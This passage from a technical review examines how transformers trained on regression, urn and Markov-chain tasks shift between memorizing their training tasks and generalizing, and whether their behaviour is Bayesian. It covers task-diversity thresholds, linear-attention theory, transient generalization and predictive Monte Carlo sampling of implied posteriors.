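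*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also found this shift consistently in linear regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns. For Markov chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports an intermediate stage in which the model could memorize only some of its training chains. This stage began above about $2^8$ chains, and a linear extrapolation suggests that the model would memorize none if trained on more than about 5,000.

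### A blurred memory of the tasks?

A network might also fail to store thousands of vectors exactly. If it stored each one only approximately, its prior would be spread around $M$ points, and with enough spread it would resemble the Gaussian distribution.

Raventós and colleagues built the predictor that this account implies. They replaced each training vector with a small Gaussian of variance $s^2$ centred on it. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of $M$ ridge-like estimates,

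$$\left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{s^2}\right)^{-1} \left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{w^{(m)}}{s^2}\right) ,$$

each pulled towards its own training vector instead of towards zero. In the example with tasks $+1$ and $-1$, setting $s^2 = 0.25$ gives estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 around the two tasks. The first gets 96% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 0.58, much closer to the true 0.5 than the unblurred estimate of 1.0.

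For each number of tasks, the smoothed predictor used the $s^2$ that gave the lowest error on new tasks. It did better than the memorizing predictor, but from $2^{13}$ tasks onwards the transformer did better still. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the blurred-memory account, but it doesn't exclude every version. Blurring the stored vectors without moving them makes the prior too wide, because each weight then has a variance of about $1 + s^2$ instead of the true variance of 1. A network that also shrank the vectors towards zero could have a more accurate prior.

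Raventós and colleagues conclude that the behaviour above $2^6$ tasks is non-Bayesian with respect to the training distribution, and that Bayesian inference with that distribution as the prior cannot fully explain in-context learning. The phrase "with respect to the training distribution" is needed because ridge regression is itself the Bayesian predictor for a Gaussian prior. Other researchers dispute whether "non-Bayesian" is the right word.

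### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises with the dimension. Raventós and colleagues trained a larger, 12-layer network on tasks with 8, 16 and 32 weights, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio fixed and allowing twice as many examples as weights. The thresholds were roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks, so doubling the dimension about doubled the threshold. This pattern is based on only three dimensions, and each threshold is known only to within about a factor of two. Still, the growth is much slower than that of the number of tasks the memorizing predictor would need to get close to ridge, which rises exponentially with the dimension. With $2^{20}$ tasks, the transformer stayed about equally close to ridge at every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor got further from ridge as the dimension grew.

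Increasing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large network weights during training, over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold. It also made networks above the threshold match ridge less closely. Because this explicit penalty has such a strong effect, Raventós and colleagues suggest that standard training may contain an implicit penalty that also favours ridge.

The paper's findings on how network size affects the threshold changed between versions. The first version reported that widening the network from 128 to 1,024 numbers per position had no visible effect. The final version reported that adding layers or width raises the threshold. A small network with four layers and a width of 64 had a threshold of about 2,900 ($2^{11.5}$) tasks, which fits the later finding. Larger networks apparently need more varied training data before they stop behaving like the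 memorizing predictor.

Other properties of the training set matter besides the number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks, far below the threshold of $2^{14}$, with the same number of weights, noise variance and prompt length as in the main experiment. They adjusted every set of tasks to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. The sets differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which measure how a distribution's tails compare with a Gaussian's. For example, the tasks $+1$ and $-1$ have the mean and variance of a standard Gaussian, but the average of their fourth powers is 1, compared with 3 for the Gaussian.

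When the 256 tasks were ordinary Gaussian draws, the transformer eventually memorized them. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the fourth-order discrepancy to 30% of its usual size, memorization started later. When they removed it entirely, the transformer kept generalizing throughout training. The last two sets give the cleanest comparison because both are symmetric around zero, unlike the ordinary draws. A random set of tasks also becomes more Gaussian as it grows, so part of the apparent effect of adding tasks may come from the set being closer to Gaussian.

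Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much of the task space the training set covered. Transformers trained on a narrow region learned in context only for tasks from that region. With wider coverage, they switched to a solution that worked for the entire space, including parts absent from training. Training on many tasks may therefore help little if the tasks all lie close together.

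### Theory for one layer of linear attention

The mathematical results on this problem mostly concern the single layer of linear attention described earlier, because its best weights have an exact formula. The layer estimates the weights as $\Gamma g$, where $g = \frac1n \sum_i y_i x_i$. For $M$ fixed tasks, define

$$R = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w^{(m)} w^{(m)\top} .$$

With standard Gaussian inputs and unlimited training prompts, minimising the expected squared error gives

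$$\Gamma = R \left( \frac{n+1}{n}\, R + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(R) + \sigma^2}{n}\, I \right)^{-1} .$$

The training tasks enter this formula only through $R$, so two sets of tasks with the same $R$ produce the same trained layer. In one dimension, the tasks $+1$ and $-1$ have $R = 1$, as does the standard Gaussian. A layer trained on those two tasks with prompts of four examples would learn the same multiplier, 0.64, as a layer trained on a new Gaussian task every time. For the earlier prompt, where $g = 0.5$, it would estimate 0.32. This estimate is poor and does not reflect the two training tasks. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention cannot express the memorizing predictor.

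The formula also shows what too few tasks do to such a layer. Along an eigenvector of $R$ with eigenvalue $r$, it multiplies $g$ by

$$\frac{n r}{(n+1)\, r + \operatorname{tr}(R) + \sigma^2} .$$

If $M$ is smaller than the number of weights $d$, the training vectors don't span every direction. In the missing directions $r = 0$, and the layer ignores any information in the prompt about them. With more than $d$ random tasks, the eigenvalues $r$ are all positive, and they approach 1 as $M$ grows. For 64 tasks with eight weights, they range from roughly 0.4 to 1.8. With 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the multipliers then range from about 0.44 to 0.74, compared with 0.63 in every direction under the Gaussian prior.

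Wu and colleagues ask how many tasks the layer needs when training data are limited. In their analysis each of the $T$ tasks supplies a single prompt, and the layer makes one pass through them. Their bound on the excess error of order $d^2/T$, mentioned earlier, is for inputs that vary equally in all directions. In general, an "effective dimension" replaces $d^2$. It adds up all pairs of input directions, counting a pair as 1 if the data vary enough along both directions for training to learn the corresponding part of $\Gamma$, and as less otherwise. If the variance of the inputs halves from each direction to the next, the bound is approximately

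$$\frac{N^2 + (\ln T)^2}{T} ,$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of examples per training prompt. The dimension $d$ no longer appears.

Their simulations are consistent with this. For such inputs, increasing the number of dimensions from 10 to 100 barely changed the error after training on 100,000 tasks. The error of a three-layer transformer trained with 64 prompts per task also approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks increased.

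Each task in the theorem appears only once, so the number of tasks equals the number of prompts. The theorem therefore gives an amount of varied training data that is enough, but it does not cover training in which a network sees the same tasks thousands of times. Besides the layer simplifications already described, it assumes that all training prompts have the same length.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2025) treats the number of tasks and the number of prompts separately. Lu, Letey and colleagues let the dimension $d$ go to infinity, with the number of tasks and the number of examples per prompt growing in proportion to $d$. The number of training prompts grows in proportion to $d^2$, which is roughly the number of entries in $\Gamma$. In this limit the error is no longer random, and they derive formulas for it on new tasks and on training tasks.

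The difference between these two errors measures how much a predictor depends on having seen the task before. For ridge, the difference is zero. For the linear layer, with long prompts and plenty of training data, it falls in proportion to $1 - M/d$ until it reaches zero at $M = d$, when the training vectors first span every direction, and it stays zero for larger $M$. With shorter prompts the change is smoother, and for large $M$ the difference shrinks like $d/M$. The memorizing predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to make its difference small.

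The theory also predicts a peak in error when the layer is trained on a fixed set of prompts. When the number of prompts is about equal to the number of entries in $\Gamma$, the layer has just enough parameters to fit all of them, including their noise, and its error on new prompts becomes very large. The error falls again with more prompts. Lu and colleagues doubt that this peak would occur in a network trained on fresh prompts at every step.

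Their analysis assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions, sets some of the layer's parameters to zero, and uses the weights that exactly minimise the training loss. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with about 100 dimensions match the formulas closely. Transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers behaved similarly at 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The difference between their errors on new and training tasks followed nearly the same curve at each dimension when plotted against $M/d$, and approached zero somewhat before $M = d$.

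For the eight weights in Raventós and colleagues' main experiment, the linear theory would put the transition at about 8 tasks, and their threshold was about 2,000 times higher. However, the theory's transition is where the error on new tasks catches up, while their threshold is where extra training data start to move the transformer in a different direction. The amount of training also differed greatly. At 20 dimensions, Lu and colleagues' transformers had a fixed set of only 4,000 prompts, which probably gave them little chance to learn the memorizing predictor.

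The more basic difference is that a linear layer cannot store individual tasks, so it generalizes once its training tasks cover every direction about equally. The eight-layer transformer could store them, and did so when there were only 64. The linear theory explains the proportional growth with dimension that both studies found, but it doesn't explain why a network that can memorize its training tasks would generalize instead.

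*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, and to test tasks with a different pattern of variation. Training on more tasks can then make the layer less accurate on new ones. The multiplier above suggests why. In directions where $r$ is small, the prompt has little effect on the layer's prediction, and a larger sample of training tasks lets the layer identify those directions more accurately. If the test tasks lie mainly in those directions, a prior that is more accurate for the training tasks is the wrong one for the test tasks. The paper's measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks also predicted the errors of transformers with softmax attention.

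## Why does the preferred prior change, and is the result still Bayesian?

A transformer can switch from one prior to another during training, even though its training tasks stay the same. With a moderate number of tasks, its predictions first come close to those of the generalizing predictor and later move to those of the memorizing predictor, a pattern called *transient generalization*. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, which explains the later move but not why the network first learns a predictor with a higher loss. In most explanations, the network learns the generalizing predictor first because it is simpler in some sense, and the most detailed explanation treats training as Bayesian inference over predictors.

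### Transient generalization in regression

Panwar and colleagues noticed the pattern in linear regression. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained two-layer transformers, each on between one and $2^{15}$ tasks with eight weights per task. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. With 182 or 256 tasks, the transformers ended up between the two predictors. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

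The detour also showed up in predictions on a training task. Throughout training, Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts, all from one task included in every training set, and calculated the main directions in which these predictions varied. The second direction roughly matched the difference between the memorizing predictor and ridge, although the calculation used neither. As the number of tasks rose towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge before turning away. The first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out most of it.

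### Four predictors for Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found a similar change in two-layer transformers trained on 4 to 2,048 fixed Markov chains with ten states (*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*). They needed four predictors to describe it, because a network can memorize or generalize, and can do either with unigram or bigram statistics.

Suppose there are two training chains with states A and B. One chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The prompt is A A A B B B.

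| Predictor | Method | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, bigram | Weights each training chain by the probability it gives to the observed moves | 0.90 |
| Memorizing, unigram | Weights each training chain by how well its long-run frequencies fit the tokens | 0.50 |
| Generalizing, bigram | Smooths the counts of moves out of B | 0.75 |
| Generalizing, unigram | Uses the share of tokens that are B | 0.50 |

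Both chains spend half their time in each state, so the memorizing unigram predictor cannot tell them apart and averages 0.9 and 0.1. The memorizing bigram predictor favours the first chain by 729 to 1.

At each point in training, Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four predictors to the network's forecasts, and the fit was almost perfect. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from the generalizing unigram predictor to the generalizing bigram predictor. After about 1,000 steps, it began to move slowly to the memorizing bigram predictor. They fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, but the weights also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and then rise.

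The order of the stages depends on the setup. In one variant with 128 chains and learned position information, the network used the memorizing unigram predictor long before either bigram predictor. With two states instead of ten, the generalizing bigram predictor almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced the circuits behind these stages, and their results show that the mechanism changes along with the prior. The generalizing bigram predictor used a statistical induction head. In the memorizing circuit, the second attention layer averaged information about all the transitions in the prompt into a single vector that identified the chain, and a feed-forward layer used this vector and the current state to make a forecast. When the researchers replaced the vector with one from a different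 chain's prompt, the network made forecasts for that other chain.

### Loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Here, Bayes' rule applies to the network's weights instead of the tasks. For $n$ training samples, the log odds of weights that implement ridge over weights that implement the memorizing predictor are approximately

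$$(\lambda_{\text{mem}} - \lambda_{\text{ridge}}) \ln n \;-\; n\,(L_{\text{ridge}} - L_{\text{mem}}) ,$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $\lambda$, the *local learning coefficient*, is roughly a count of how many parameters must have precise values.

If the memorizing solution has the larger $\lambda$, the first term favours ridge and the second favours memorizing. The second term grows faster, so it eventually outweighs the first. For example, with a difference of 50 in $\lambda$ and 0.01 in loss, ridge has the higher posterior probability until about 54,500 samples. More training tasks should raise $\lambda_{\text{mem}}$ and reduce the loss difference, both of which delay the switch to memorizing.

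To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for trained networks from how much the loss rose at nearby weights. For networks that ended up memorizing, the estimate grew with the number of tasks and exceeded the value for ridge from about the point where transient generalization began, which supports the explanation. However, the estimate stopped growing above 32 tasks, although a network that memorizes more tasks should need more parameters. They suggest that these networks only approximated the memorizing predictor. They also stress that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference over weights, so the formula is at best a qualitative guide to training.

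### Training as a choice between two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, express the trade-off as a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem given the learner's limits. Each network learned one of three tasks: predicting draws from urns with unknown proportions of coloured balls, linear regression, or labelling a noisy copy of an item from the prompt.

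The formula describes a network's prediction as a weighted average of two predictions, $M$ from the memorizing predictor and $G$ from the generalizing predictor:

$$p_M\, M + (1 - p_M)\, G .$$

The weight $p_M$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks. Its log odds are

$$\ln \frac{p_M}{1 - p_M} = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\, \big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big) .$$

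In the first term, $\Delta L(D)$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. If a Bayesian made full use of every training sequence, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network learns less efficiently and that its loss falls as a power law, $L(N) \approx L(\infty) + A/N^{\alpha}$. They define the effective amount of data as the sum of $A/n^{\alpha}$ over all steps $n$ up to $N$, divided by the predictor's loss. This grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so if $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice the evidence. The constant $\gamma$ absorbs $A$ and the predictor's loss. Treating $\gamma$ as constant is a rough approximation, because the two predictors have different losses and both vary with $D$.

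The second term comes from the prior over predictors, which assumes that networks favour simple functions and gives a predictor $Q$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K_Q^{\beta}}$. $K_Q$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so the researchers estimated it by compression. They compressed the Python code for each predictor and any stored numbers it needed with four standard programs, and used the smallest compressed size in bits.

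The memorizing predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, so its estimated complexity grows with $D$, while the generalizing predictor's stays the same. A table of 256 tasks with eight 32-bit numbers each takes 65,536 bits before compression. With $\beta = 1$, a table of that size would reduce the prior probability by a factor of $2^{65{,}536}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor would be only $2^{256}$.

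This leaves three unknown constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The researchers chose them by fitting the weighted average to the network's predictions on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$, and kept the other 20% for testing. The same three constants had to fit all 11 training runs in a set. Park and colleagues' method, which fits new weights at every checkpoint, would have needed more than 900 numbers for many of these sets.

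Across 72 sets of runs, the mean $R^2$ between the formula's predictions and the network's was 0.97 for regression. The mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification. The fit worsened when the researchers removed any of the three constants. Without $\beta$, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily, and without $\alpha$, it predicted memorization much too early.

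### When the switch happens

Setting the log odds to zero gives the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

$$N^* = \left[ \frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)} \right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the fraction grows. The exponent magnifies this growth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the fraction makes the switch happen four times as late.

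In the urn experiments, the time of the switch did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Testing this took 2 million training steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512, with a learning rate that decreased during training. In both cases, the switch came later than the formula predicted.

Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width, consistent with a weaker complexity penalty in larger networks. Because the researchers fitted $\beta$ separately at each width, the formula describes this effect without predicting it. Park and colleagues found the same tendency with Markov chains: a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before the generalizing bigram predictor appeared.

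### Does generalization last with many tasks?

Raventós and colleagues reported that above the task-diversity threshold, more training moves predictions closer to those of ridge regression. With a small network, the learning curves for 500,000 and 2 million steps were similar, and above the threshold they resembled the curve for unlimited tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion that such networks only get closer to the generalizing predictor. They measure a network's *relative distance*,

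$$\frac12 \left( 1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)} \right) ,$$

where $d(h, G)$ and $d(h, M)$ are the distances from the network $h$ to the two predictors. The result is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one. In regression with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance kept rising over 100,000 steps, although the network was also getting closer to ridge.

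A network can get closer to ridge while its relative distance from ridge grows. Suppose the two predictors are 8 units apart, and the network moves from 4 units from ridge and 10 from the memorizing predictor to 3 and 7. It is now closer to both, but its relative distance has doubled from 0.125 to 0.25. The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible, but the groups disagree about what happens with much longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the network to move away from ridge eventually, as it did with 64 tasks, but they did not train the networks with more tasks long enough to test this.

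Gibson, Cui and Reddy suggest that the network's capacity sets a limit. In their Markov chain experiments with $K$ chains, the delay between the start of generalization and the first signs of memorization grew roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$. Going from 1,000 to 6,000 chains would multiply the delay by 36, and above about 7,000 the network would generalize indefinitely. This too is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. Carroll and colleagues' theory implies that networks should always move away from ridge eventually. They leave open whether their own networks stayed near ridge because of limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

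### Explanations without a fitted preference for simplicity

An ordinary Bayesian learner can show transient generalization without any preference for simple predictors. Suppose all training sequences come from one coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior, and the learner assumes that the prompt comes from the same coin. After $H$ heads in $N$ training tosses and $h$ heads in $n$ prompt tosses, its forecast for heads is

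$$\frac{H + h + 1}{N + n + 2} .$$

Suppose the training coin lands heads 80% of the time and the prompt is four tails from a new coin. With no training data, the learner's forecast probability of heads is 1/6, matching the generalizing predictor. After 10 training tosses with 8 heads it is 9/16, and after 1,000 tosses with 800 heads it is about 0.80, nearly matching the memorizing predictor. Each forecast is the best possible under the learner's assumptions, and the learner stops adapting to new coins only because it has learned about the training coin.

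Cagnetta and Christensen, in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analyse a learner of this kind for the urn task. It knows that there are $D$ urns and $k$ colours but not the proportions. After $N$ training sequences of $T$ draws, its average loss exceeds the memorizing predictor's by about

$$\frac{D(k-1)}{2NT} ,$$

which is half the number of unknown proportions divided by the number of draws. Memorizing therefore requires many more draws than $Dk$. The generalizing rule is a linear function of the colour counts with about $k^2$ parameters, so the data needed to learn it do not depend on $D$. With enough urns, it comes first.

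One-layer transformers followed both predictions, although the theory has no fitted constants. The linear growth with $D$ it predicts seems to conflict with the faster growth Wurgaft and colleagues observed. But Cagnetta and Christensen counted training sequences and tuned the training procedure for each amount of data, while Wurgaft and colleagues counted steps under a preset procedure. The faster growth may partly reflect how inefficiently ordinary training uses data. Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorizing", because the predictor stores the urns, not individual training sequences.

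Turnbull and Simon explain the generalizing stage in regression as underfitting, in which the model has learned only the simpler terms of the memorizing predictor. They analysed kernel regression, a method with fixed features, where they could calculate what the model learns as its training data grow. It first learns the average training task, then a term proportional to $\sum_i y_i\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. A single layer of linear attention uses the same quantity, which approximates ridge regression on long prompts. Later terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull the predictions towards those tasks.

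This explains why a rule that works on new tasks comes first, but it doesn't explain why transformers match ridge regression so closely. A rule that uses only this sum is far less accurate than ridge on prompts of ordinary length.

How quickly circuits form also matters. Gibson, Cui and Reddy found that networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them without first forming an induction head, while networks trained on more chains formed one first. Slowing only the learning of the attention pattern that the induction head needs roughly doubled this threshold, without changing what the network could compute or the loss of either predictor. When they sped up memorization by giving a later layer the identity of the chain that produced the prompt, the threshold rose tenfold. Their explanation is that whichever circuit becomes useful first then receives most of the training signal.

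### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

In the first sense, a network is Bayesian if it is optimal for the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore call networks above the threshold non-Bayesian. That is accurate for networks whose predictions stay near those of ridge regression, and for any network during the generalizing stage of transient generalization.

The same networks are close to Bayes-optimal for the distribution from which the experimenters drew the training tasks. This second sense of "Bayesian" also fits, but it doesn't explain the networks' behaviour, because the training loss favours the memorizing predictor.

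Wurgaft and colleagues propose a third sense, in which a network is Bayesian if its predictions are optimal given the training data and a prior that favours simple predictors. They argue that the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian. They cautiously conclude that it is approximately Bayesian, assuming a preference for simplicity and a less than proportional gain from additional data.

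### Could the third claim have failed?

A Bayesian description can hardly fail to fit a network at a single point in training. If the network gives the memorizing predictor a weight of 0.3, the log odds are −0.85, and some prior will always produce that number. Calling the network optimal for that prior therefore adds no information beyond the measured weight.

The claim is more restrictive when applied to a whole set of runs, because the same three constants must fit different numbers of tasks and lengths of training. The formula also implies that, for a fixed set of tasks, the weight on the memorizing predictor can only rise during training, because the loss term grows while the complexity term stays the same. A network that went from memorizing to generalizing would therefore contradict the formula. Park and colleagues saw such a change with a moderate number of Markov chains, where the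 network began by memorizing, switched to generalizing, and then slowly returned to memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings where two predictors explain most of the behaviour, and expect that adding unigram and bigram versions would be straightforward. These additions might explain the behaviour on Markov chains, but a longer list of predictors with adjustable priors would also be harder to refute.

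Some of the researchers' choices made a good fit easier. They chose a cut-off by hand to exclude the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network well. The test cases came from the same range of tasks and training steps as the cases used for fitting, so they mostly tested interpolation. In three of the classification settings, the compression estimate failed to explain why networks trained on few tasks memorized those tasks, so the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five to repair the fit.

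The formula also leaves out part of Bayes' rule. A full Bayesian average over two predictors would update their weights on the prompt, as in Bayesian model averaging over chains of different orders, but the formula's weights depend only on training. Take the earlier regression example with training tasks $+1$ and $-1$ and four examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The memorizing predictor estimates the weight as 1.0 and ridge as 0.47. If training gave the two predictors equal weight, the formula would give 0.74. But the prompt is about 3.2 times as probable under the Gaussian prior as under the two-task prior, so a full Bayesian average would give 0.60. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from training tasks and describe new tasks as an important next step.

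The strongest argument that the formula is more than curve-fitting is that it predicts many outputs from few constants, without access to the network's weights, and fits worse if any constant is removed. This is good evidence that the formula describes the transition well. It is weaker evidence that a preference for short programs causes the transition, because other accounts also predict that the move to the memorizing predictor is gradual and comes later when there are more tasks.

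Turnbull and Simon's sets of 256 tasks provide a more specific test, because whether a transformer memorized a set depended on the set's fourth-order statistics. The task tables should compress to about the same size, so the formula's complexity term would be nearly equal for all the sets. The loss term could in principle explain why transformers memorized some sets and not others, but the result suggests that compressed size misses something that makes a set hard for a transformer to memorize.

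Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a predictor's program length is linked to how hard it is to implement in a transformer, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation. They also report a departure from Bayesian behaviour that their assumptions don't cover. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards the memorizing predictor before they reached it, although its weight should approach 1 under the formula. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes fixed this, but in regression it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak and not when it took 5,000. Aswadi and colleagues look for the same transitions in the posterior implied by a model's forecasts.

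## Do matching predictions show that the model holds a posterior?

Matching predictions alone do not show that a transformer holds a posterior. Different posteriors can give the same prediction, so a transformer that matches the optimal predictor may correspond to a different posterior from the expected one. It might also compute the right prediction without representing a posterior anywhere. Researchers investigate the first possibility by sampling long continuations from the model, and the second by reading and changing its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each position.

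### Different posteriors, same predictions

Aswadi and colleagues use the earlier regression example, with two weights and a single observation, $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, to illustrate the problem. They compare a Gaussian prior with a *spike-and-slab* prior, under which each weight is probably at or near zero but may come from a wide distribution. Both posteriors have the mean $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both predict 0 for a new input of $(1, -1)$. But the predictive distribution for that input has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

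Suppose there is no noise and the spike-and-slab prior makes each weight exactly zero with probability 0.8 and standard Gaussian otherwise. The weights must add up to 1. The posterior gives probability 0.45 to $(1, 0)$, 0.45 to $(0, 1)$ and only 0.10 to vectors with two nonzero weights. The output for $(1, -1)$ is therefore 1 or −1 with probability 0.90. Under the Gaussian prior, the output is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41.

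A network trained on squared error cannot express this difference, because its best output is the mean. Testing more prompts helps, because these two priors give different means for most other inputs. For example, after the observation $x = (1, 0.5)$ and $y = 1$, the posterior means are $(0.80, 0.40)$ and $(0.71, 0.59)$. But some posteriors have the same mean after every prompt, since the ridge predictor depends only on the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance.

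A network trained on log loss outputs a full distribution for the next token, but several posteriors can fit that too. For a coin, the forecast for the next toss depends only on the posterior mean of the bias. Suppose one prior is uniform and another has two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.211 and 0.789 ($\frac12 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{12}}$). Both priors have the same first three moments, which determine the probability of every sequence of up to three tosses, so they give identical forecasts for the first three tosses whatever the outcomes. The forecasts first differ on the fourth toss. After three heads, the probability of another head is 0.80 under the uniform prior and 0.78 under the other.

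With more coins, the predictions first differ after more tosses. A set of 16 suitably chosen and weighted coins gives every sequence of up to 31 tosses the same probability as the uniform prior does. De Finetti's theorem guarantees a unique prior only when the forecasts cover sequences of every length.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

Long sequences can separate posteriors that short ones cannot. *Predictive Monte Carlo*, a method from Bayesian statistics that Aswadi and colleagues apply to transformers, uses the model itself to generate them:

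1. Give the model a prompt, such as a record of 5 heads and 27 tails.
2. Draw the next token at random from the model's forecast, add it to the sequence, and repeat this many times.
3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads.
4. Go back to the original prompt and generate another continuation, until there are at least a hundred estimates.

The estimates are approximate samples from the model's implied posterior. If the prompt is empty, they are samples from its implied prior.

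The method works because the model's own samples change its later forecasts, as observed tosses would. If the first few sampled tosses are mostly heads, the forecast for heads rises and more heads tend to follow, so the share of heads settles at different values in different continuations. For an exact Bayesian predictor given an empty prompt, the shares would cluster around 0.211 and 0.789 under the two-coin prior and spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the uniform prior.

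For the prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, Aswadi and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each from a trained transformer and estimated the probability of heads from each one. The distribution of these estimates closely matched the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28). Stopping after 450 tosses makes little difference here, because exact Bayesian forecasts would give estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.062, compared with 0.064 for the posterior itself.

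For an urn, the estimate is the share of each colour, and for a Markov chain it is the matrix of smoothed transition frequencies. For regression, the experimenters draw each new input, the model supplies the output, and they estimate the weights by least squares on all the input-output pairs.

The method needs a model that predicts a distribution. If a ridge predictor received its own mean predictions as new outputs, each new example would fit the current weights perfectly, so the weights would never change and every continuation would lead to the same estimate. Aswadi and colleagues therefore divided the range of regression outputs into 256 bins and trained on log loss.

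### Results for urns, regression and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on fixed sets of urns with 12 colours, regressions with eight weights, and Markov chains with ten states. They compared the samples with the posteriors underlying the memorizing and generalizing predictors.

With eight urns, eight regression tasks or four chains, the samples from an empty prompt matched the training prior. After a prompt from a training task, they matched the memorizing posterior. The match was looser for Markov chains, and the researchers suggest several reasons. A chain has 90 free parameters and an urn has 11, but the two networks were about the same size. The reference posterior also leaves out the probability of the first state, which is one of only eight factors in the likelihood of an eight-token prompt. The estimator probably contributes too, because a 400-token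 continuation has about 40 transitions out of each state and the smoothing adds ten imaginary ones, which pulls a typical row about a fifth of the way towards uniform.

The implied posterior also showed the shift from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training tasks grew. It showed transient generalization too, most clearly with 32 urns, 32 regression tasks or eight chains.

For urns, the shift with the number of tasks appeared in the samples but not in the next-token forecasts on the same 16-draw prompts. Aswadi and colleagues attribute this to the network behaving more like the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. The forecast comparison uses only the first 16 draws, while the samples depend on forecasts up to draw 255. The samples may therefore have shown the shift because they cover later positions, not because comparing posteriors is better than comparing forecasts.

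In one regression test, the network trained on eight tasks received eight examples from a new task, and its sampled posterior resembled neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior. The network may really differ from both posteriors on such prompts, or its forecasts may not correspond to any posterior, in which case the estimates are not posterior samples. Aswadi and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right.

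### When are the samples valid?

The method is valid for urns and regression if the model's forecasts define an exchangeable sequence. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that the forecasts form a *martingale*, which means that the average forecast after the next observation equals the current forecast. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, for example, the optimal forecast for heads is 6/34. The next toss changes it to 7/35 or 6/35, and the average is

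$$\frac{6}{34} \cdot \frac{7}{35} + \frac{28}{34} \cdot \frac{6}{35} = \frac{6}{34} .$$

Still weaker conditions allow the forecast to drift on average, as long as the drift shrinks toward zero in a suitable sense. Small drifts matter because they add up. A drift of $0.01/n$ after $n$ tosses starts at about 0.0003 per toss, but over 450 tosses it would move the forecast by 0.027, about 40% of the posterior's standard deviation.

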